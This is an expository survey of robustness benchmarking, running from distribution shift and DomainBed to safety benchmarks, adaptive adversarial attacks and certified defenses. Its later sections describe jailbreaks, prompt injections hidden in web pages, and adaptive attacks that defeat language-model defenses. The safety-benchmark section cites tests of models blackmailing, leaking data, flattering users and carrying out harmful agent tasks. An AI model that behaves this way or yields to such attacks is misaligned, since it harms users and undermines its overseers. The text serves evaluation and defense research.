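If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under changed conditions, a researcher can go on improving the ordinary score and expect the gains to carry over. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied how often this works, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. To straighten the curves, they stretched the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a single point is harder to gain. The table gives the share of the variation in changed accuracy that a straight line then explained:

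| Training data | Changed test | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images) | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 99.7% |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 98.4% |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 88% for models first trained on ImageNet, 54% for the others |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | 44% |

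The most worrying exception was a set of tissue slides in which a program has to detect whether a patch contains a tumor. Among models that were right 95 percent of the time on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Someone choosing a model for the new hospital would learn almost nothing from its accuracy at the familiar ones.

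A simple theory explains some of this. Picture the examples of two categories as two round clouds of points, and suppose that the change multiplies the distance between their centers by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a program that separates the clouds with a straight boundary,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{changed accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

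where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, a program with 84 percent accuracy falls to about 76, and one with 98 percent falls to about 92. The better program stays ahead.

The theory requires the clouds of data points to keep their shape, but plain random noise changes the shape of real image data. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise that varied in the same pattern as the images, the share of variation explained rose from 44 to 93 percent. The theory also requires the change to be independent of the models being tested, so it fails if an adversary picks the change after studying them.

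The line can even slope downward, so that the models with the best ordinary scores do worst on changed data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can cause this. Nobody has a dependable way to tell in advance which kind of change a model will face, so a hospital still needs to test the model on its own slides.

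### DomainBed and the missing progress

Researchers in *domain generalization* try to do better than the line. They train a program on data from several sources, or domains, and test it on a domain left out of training. For example, they might train it on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. By 2020 the field had produced dozens of algorithms for this problem, and new papers regularly reported gains, but they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing their settings.

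*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare eight specialized algorithms with standard training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. Every algorithm used the same networks, the same seven datasets and 20 random choices of settings. The whole study was repeated three times, with 45,900 networks trained in all.

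Standard training beat the best published results on the four datasets for which they made the comparison:

| Dataset | Best published result | Standard training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Part of this advantage came from a larger network and better preparation of the images, so the table doesn't prove that the earlier algorithms were worthless. In a fairer comparison, where every algorithm had these advantages, standard training averaged 67.0 percent over the seven datasets and the best special algorithm averaged 67.2. Much of the field's apparent progress had probably come from better networks and more careful tuning.

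DomainBed also exposed a way to create false progress without meaning to. Every algorithm has settings that someone must choose, and many papers didn't explain how they had chosen them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared choosing them with data from the training domains and choosing them with data from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have. These are the results on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose color is a misleading clue, for standard training and for invariant risk minimization, an algorithm that looks for patterns that hold in every domain:

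| Data used to choose settings | Standard training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The special algorithm leads by almost 12 points when researchers can use the test domain to choose settings, but the lead disappears when they can't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

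DomainBed is the strongest case for a common task in robustness research. It didn't raise anyone's score by much, but it showed researchers that they had been measuring their own tuning. Others soon adopted it. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) used it to compare a new method with 18 others. The paper also reports that the released code did not reproduce the published numbers because it drew different random settings, a fault that an outsider could find only because the code was public.

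But a fair comparison doesn't make the tasks worth doing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked why anyone who needed to classify cartoons wouldn't just label a few, and suggested using data from different hospitals or cities instead. The choice of datasets may also hide the benefits of special algorithms. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that they help more when the misleading clue is simple and changes strongly between domains, as color does, than when the differences are subtle, as in most of DomainBed. In its test on Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization beat standard training by three points with 500 training examples and one point with 2,000.

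### When the test is no longer new

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions as long as they were trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Newer models are trained on enormous collections of web pictures, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures much like ImageNet-C's in one such collection. A high score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on many blurred pictures.

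Li and colleagues' replacement uses six distortions that rarely appear online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. It separated models much better than older benchmarks did. Scores across nine models trained on web pictures had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average standard deviation of about 10 on other tests of this kind. Li and colleagues also showed the pictures to 19 people in a laboratory. In earlier studies, people had easily beaten models at recognizing distorted pictures, but the best models now matched or beat the best people.

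The new test is an improvement because the models probably hadn't been trained on its distortions. But its images are even less like anything a camera would record, so researchers need to check separately how well its results hold for natural changes. The distortions will also stop being new to the models if developers start training on similar images.

Training on unusual cases can also make models worse at ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that handle both pictures and text on examples with misleading clues. As the training included more kinds of clue, the models did better on kinds they hadn't seen but worse on ordinary examples. A benchmark that scored only the misleading cases would not have shown this decline.

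### Safety scores that follow capability

Effective robustness asks how much of a score is left after subtracting what general ability would predict. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked much the same about AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted average of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then computed how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed the ranking by capability. These are some of the correlations, with every benchmark turned so that higher means safer:

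| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
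| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were effectively capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Negative correlations point to problems that got worse as models improved.

ImageNet-A, an image recognition benchmark used to test robustness, followed capability even more closely than the benchmarks in the table. Its correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 0.98. Taori and colleagues had already found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The benchmark consists of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, but they were not especially hard for the next generation of networks.

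Ren and colleagues doubt that good intentions can prevent this. Early research on corruptions had measures that controlled for ordinary accuracy, such as the relative mCE, but later papers gradually returned to measures that don't. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create ImageNet-C, is a coauthor of *Safetywashing*. The paper recommends building the control into the metric so that nobody can leave it out.

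Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, raised a good objection. Newer models are more capable, but their developers have also had more time to make them safe, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with more safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the models and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models grow.

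That is a reasonable use for them, provided nobody treats a low correlation as a mark of quality, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. The summary also limits the criticism to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores, not those that only check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

### Safety scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks test models' actions as agents more than their knowledge, and their scores correlate less with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models turn to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The field uses its labels so loosely that Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of that rating as an alignment benchmark.

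In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used two knowledge tests to compare models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did well on the tests also tended to succeed at ordinary customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60). The correlation between test scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios was −0.44 among the first 21 models and −0.16 among 40. The correlation with resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The uncertainty is large, but more capable models were not consistently safer on either measure.

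AgentHarm and R-Judge scores both had a low correlation with capability, but they weren't interchangeable. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognizing harmless behavior in R-Judge, where models review records of what agents did. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model may look safer than it is.

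R-Judge had a more basic fault. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}=0.69$$

Five of the 21 models scored lower than a program that raises the alarm at everything, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer who picked a model by this score might choose that program over any of the five.

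Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from too few models. With seven models, better scores on AgentHarm seemed to go with poorer recognition of harmless records, at a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Comparisons of safety benchmarks often include only a few models, so many of the patterns they report could be due to chance.

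Safety scores also change with conditions, as image recognition scores do. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives models harmful requests based on laws and policies, and scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores fell on average when the wording of the requests was updated, and also when the requests were in languages other than English. In those languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 0.12 and Qwen3-235B's by 0.07, even though Qwen's developers had built it for many languages. A company that tests only in English therefore can't assume that its safety training protects users of other languages equally well.

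## Robustness to an adversary

Tests with fog, new cameras or unfamiliar languages measure how often a model fails under conditions chosen beforehand. An adversary searches for conditions that make the model fail. The claim that a model withstands an adversary therefore covers every input the adversary may use, and one failure refutes it. A fixed test contains only a few of those inputs, and they don't change in response to the defense, so it is a poor way to judge such a claim.

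In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure, but an adversary who knows where to search may find one quickly.

### The worst case as a formula

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model err. In the most studied version, the adversary starts with an ordinary picture and may change each number in it by at most a small amount ε. The usual limit for the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Computers typically store a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8, which people seldom notice.

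A developer who wants a network to withstand such changes has to solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change. The double bars give the size of the largest entry of δ, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. In the inner maximum, the adversary picks the change to each picture that makes L largest for this particular network. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for the network with the lowest average L under these changes. An ordinary benchmark has no inner maximum, because its inputs stay the same whatever network a team submits.

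The matching score is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that a network gets right under every allowed change. Nobody can measure it by trying all the changes, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so computer scientists know of no fast method that always works.

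Evaluators attack the network instead. If δᵢᴬ is the change that attack A finds for picture i, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{A})=y_i\big]$$

where the sum counts the pictures that the network still gets right. If it gets 7,000 of 10,000 right under one attack, its robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 70 percent. If a second attack fools it on another 1,000, the figure is at most 60 percent. Any attack can lower this upper bound, but a failed attack proves nothing, because it may have missed a change that would have worked.

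A team that attacks its own defense carelessly gets a good score. This reverses the incentives of a common task such as speech recognition, where careless work got a bad score.

### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were supported by tests rather than proofs, and were supposed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven shared a flaw. An attack searches for inputs that the network misclassifies, and these defenses made the usual search methods fail but left such inputs in place. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to the flaw and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Four of the defenses, tested on their own, had an accuracy of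 zero under attack.

One of the two defenses without the flaw was *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of the flaw. One is that an attacker who can see inside the network does worse than one who can't, which shouldn't happen because the first could ignore the extra information. They warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test anyway, though a defense can show none of the five signs and still have the flaw.

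The field responded to the criticism, and by 2020 nearly all new defense papers reported results against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for one particular defense, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose 13 recent defenses from three leading conferences and got past all of them, finding that most added no robustness.

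Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. The defenders had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every published defense fails. It does show that neither peer review nor a sincere attempt at self-testing was enough to catch the failures. Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so the evidence relies on a small group of people. However, the researchers released their code so that others could repeat the attacks, and 12 of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, while the other team never replied.

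### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own attack. A month later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the same failures on the lack of an automatic test. They argued that even teams that followed published guidelines could go wrong as long as testing a defense required expert tuning.

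Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that runs without any settings to adjust. A picture counts as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, and a version of the suite that needs slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. The standard suite lowered the figure by more than 10 percent for 13 models. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defense should pass.

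*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack to suit each defense. The program found between 3 and 51 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses, and did about as well or better on the others. Part of the attacker's work can therefore be automated, but testing with a standard suite such as AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some defenses.

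RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, is meant to keep the benefits of a common task without relying entirely on a fixed test. The organizers run the attacks themselves. They exclude three kinds of design, such as networks with random steps, that tend to defeat standard attacks without making a network more robust. The software flags results that look unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack, whose result then appears beside the standard one. For the top three entries of 2021, further attacks lowered the scores by less than a tenth of a point, though those attacks came from the models' own developers.

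Excluding some designs makes the scores more reliable, but it also keeps out good ideas that depend on those designs. Croce and colleagues accept this bias and say they will relax the rules once someone finds a reliable way to test the excluded models.

Progress has been real but slow. In 2018, adversarial training kept accuracy at 47 percent under a slightly different attack. The best entry on CIFAR-10 reached 66.6 percent in 2021 and 71.1 percent in 2023. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record from 73.7 to 75.3 percent. On ImageNet, where the limit on perturbations is half as large, it raised the record from 59.6 to 62.1 percent.

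The latest gain deserves some caution, because some of it may come from making successful attacks harder to find. Amini and colleagues take a network that has already had adversarial training and add a step that erases small variations in its internal activity. They add it after training because it would block the signals that training depends on, and it could also hinder an automatic attack. The best test would be attacks designed for this model.

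*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the 75.3 percent model as the most robust. None of the 98 models Bunzel found on that leaderboard dates from after 2024, perhaps partly because many researchers had moved on to language models.

Bunzel's main subject is the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered pictures, which robustness papers seldom report. The leading robust model gets 93.6 percent of these pictures right and the best ordinary model gets 99.5 percent, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the two networks have different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points, and on ImageNet it was 8.5 points. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably choose an ordinary model.

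A perfect score may not be possible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million computer-generated images. They predicted from the results that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent however much computing power developers used. Matching human performance by scaling up existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

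They also showed altered pictures to people, who labelled about 90 percent correctly. In most of the remaining cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer agreed that one altered picture of a horse showed a horse. The study was small, but it reveals an unusual problem with the ground truth, which assumes that a small change never alters the right answer. This assumption is wrong more often as networks improve, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that also confuse people. The benchmark therefore makes networks look further from human performance than they are.

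### Proof instead of attack

*Certified robustness* replaces the attack with a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the network's answer for a given picture. The idea is simplest for a program that adds up the numbers xᵢ in a picture with weights wᵢ and answers "cat" if the total s is positive. If no number changes by more than ε, the total can't change by more than

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

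If the absolute values of the weights add up to 30 and ε is 8/255, no allowed change can move the total by more than about 0.94. A picture with a total of 1.5 is certainly safe, but one with 0.5 may not be.

A deep network passes the picture through many layers, so the exact limit soon becomes too hard to compute. Researchers can instead calculate a range that must contain each layer's output, using the range from the layer before. This method assumes the worst case at every layer, even when those cases couldn't all happen together, so the final range is usually too wide and many safe pictures get no certificate. Another method, randomized smoothing, has the network classify many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It works with larger networks, but each answer requires many runs and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

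An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. If a network still classifies 60 percent of the pictures correctly under attack and proofs cover 40 percent, its robust accuracy is between 40 and 60 percent. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their leaderboard because the lower bounds are often far too low, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. Training for certification tightens the bounds but restricts what the network can learn, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were fairly large. Jessica Hullman recalls a nearly flat graph, which suggests that progress has stayed slow.

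Certified accuracy is in one way a better score for a common task than accuracy under attack, because no future attacker can lower it if the proof and the software are correct. A leaderboard of certificates therefore doesn't need a referee who is good at devising attacks. But each certificate covers only a very narrow set of changes. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice but which changes many pixel values by much more.

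### Is a small change the right test?

The limit on pixel changes became standard largely because it was convenient. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that more than 50 recent defense papers used essentially this limit, often citing security as a motivation. It also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing case.

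Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to evade software that detects copied video, but viewers don't mind if the picture looks different. Spammers write their own messages, so they have no original to stay close to. Papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but it would be easier to knock the sign over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

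Gilmer and colleagues also tested how far success under the small-change rule carried over to other changes. Nobody had broken the best defense for MNIST's handwritten digits under that rule, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered the pictures visibly while leaving every digit easy to read.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped introduce the rule. According to the paper, he and his colleagues meant it as a "toy problem where evaluation would be easy", and hoped that a solution would also help with harder problems. But evaluation proved so difficult that researchers kept publishing defenses and then refuting them. The best solutions mostly relied on training directly for the metric, and did not help with the harder problems.

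Defenders of the rule, including Goodfellow and several of the researchers who broke the defenses, reply that it is a minimal test case. Carlini and colleagues concede that the rule is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well. But it is precise enough that a claim can be shown to be wrong, and they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

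The reply is sound but limited. If a real attacker can make every small change and others besides, a model can't be more robust against that attacker than against small changes alone. This justifies using the rule to reject defenses, but hill climbing also requires that a gain under the rule bring a gain against the wider threat. Suppose model A gets 70 percent right under small changes and none under the full range, while model B gets 50 and 20 percent. Both results are consistent with the argument, yet a leaderboard for small changes would rank A first, even though B is more robust to the full range. The MNIST result shows that this problem is not just theoretical.

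### Language models

Many researchers have since turned to language models, where they study jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these problems are harder to define, solve and score than the problem of adversarial examples for image classifiers, which is itself unsolved.

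The first difficulty is defining failure. A picture of a cat has a right label, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and people without the relevant expertise struggle to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. It is also unclear which inputs a test should allow. With pictures, it made sense to limit how much the attacker could change the image, because the right answer depended on the original. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no natural limit on the input. In some versions of the problem, the attacker may even retrain the model.

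Automatic attacks were also weaker here than they had been for images. When Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people still found worse failures than any program did, so evaluators had no equivalent of AutoAttack to run as a minimum test.

Another language model usually does the scoring by judging whether an answer is harmful. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score and still miss everything the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a test must also measure helpfulness, which depends on what users want. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so two laboratories that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

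Rando and colleagues take several objections seriously. These problems may seem harder only because researchers have moved from toy examples to real security. Preventing a few kinds of answer might also be easier than classifying every picture correctly, and newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply to the last point that average resistance may have improved while the worst case has hardly changed, and that poor evaluation makes it difficult to tell. This is partly a disagreement about aims. A company that wants fewer harmful answers overall can reasonably count a better average as progress, but the average is a poor measure of safety if one successful attack could do serious damage.

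They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to show that a deployed system can do harm or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration of harm is worth having even if nobody can score it precisely. Research aimed at understanding should work on smaller, well-defined problems, much as the small-change rule once allowed. That advice is sensible, but the rule's history suggests checking early whether solutions to the small problem help with the large one.

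The pattern of 2018 and 2020 has since recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A high score on a fixed collection of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a language model will withstand an attacker who studies its defense. Testing against these known attacks can still reveal a bad defense or show whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

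### Contests with live attackers

If a fixed test can't represent an opponent who reacts, an organizer can recruit real attackers. Such a contest keeps the shared task, the agreed score and the referee, but the attackers create the test inputs after seeing the defenses, and everyone works on the same models instead of the same data.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted early contests of this kind in 2017 and 2018. Croce and colleagues point out that each contest had a deadline, so it could identify only the best defenses at the time. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defenses and invited outsiders to refute them, had no deadline but received few attacks. Breaking someone else's defense takes skill and time, and volunteers had little reason to do it. Organizers have made attacking language models more attractive. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites a global competition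 called HackAPrompt and an online game called Tensor Trust, both of which collected people's attempts to manipulate a model.

The score in a live contest depends on how hard the attackers try. A defense that nobody attacked will look unbeatable, and a famous one may look weak because hundreds of people attacked it. For a fair ranking, the same attackers need to spend about the same effort on every entry. The organizers should also report that effort, because "no success in 500 hours by ten experienced attackers" is more informative than a percentage alone.

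The referee's job also changes from guarding an answer sheet to deciding whether each successful input was within the rules and whether the model's response was a failure. Carlini and colleagues ask that every defense come with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Without one, the two sides have no agreed basis for deciding whether an attack counted. Carlini and colleagues also follow a long-standing principle of cryptography, that a defense should withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Companies that keep their safeguards secret would have to reveal them, at least to the contestants, before a contest could test this.

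Repeated rounds would resemble practice more closely than a single contest. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it matters who moves first. If defenders can respond to each new attack, as the operators of spam filters do, they don't need a model that withstands everything. The speed of their repairs may matter more than their score in any one round. But a developer who releases a model's weights publicly can't recall them, so that model has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.
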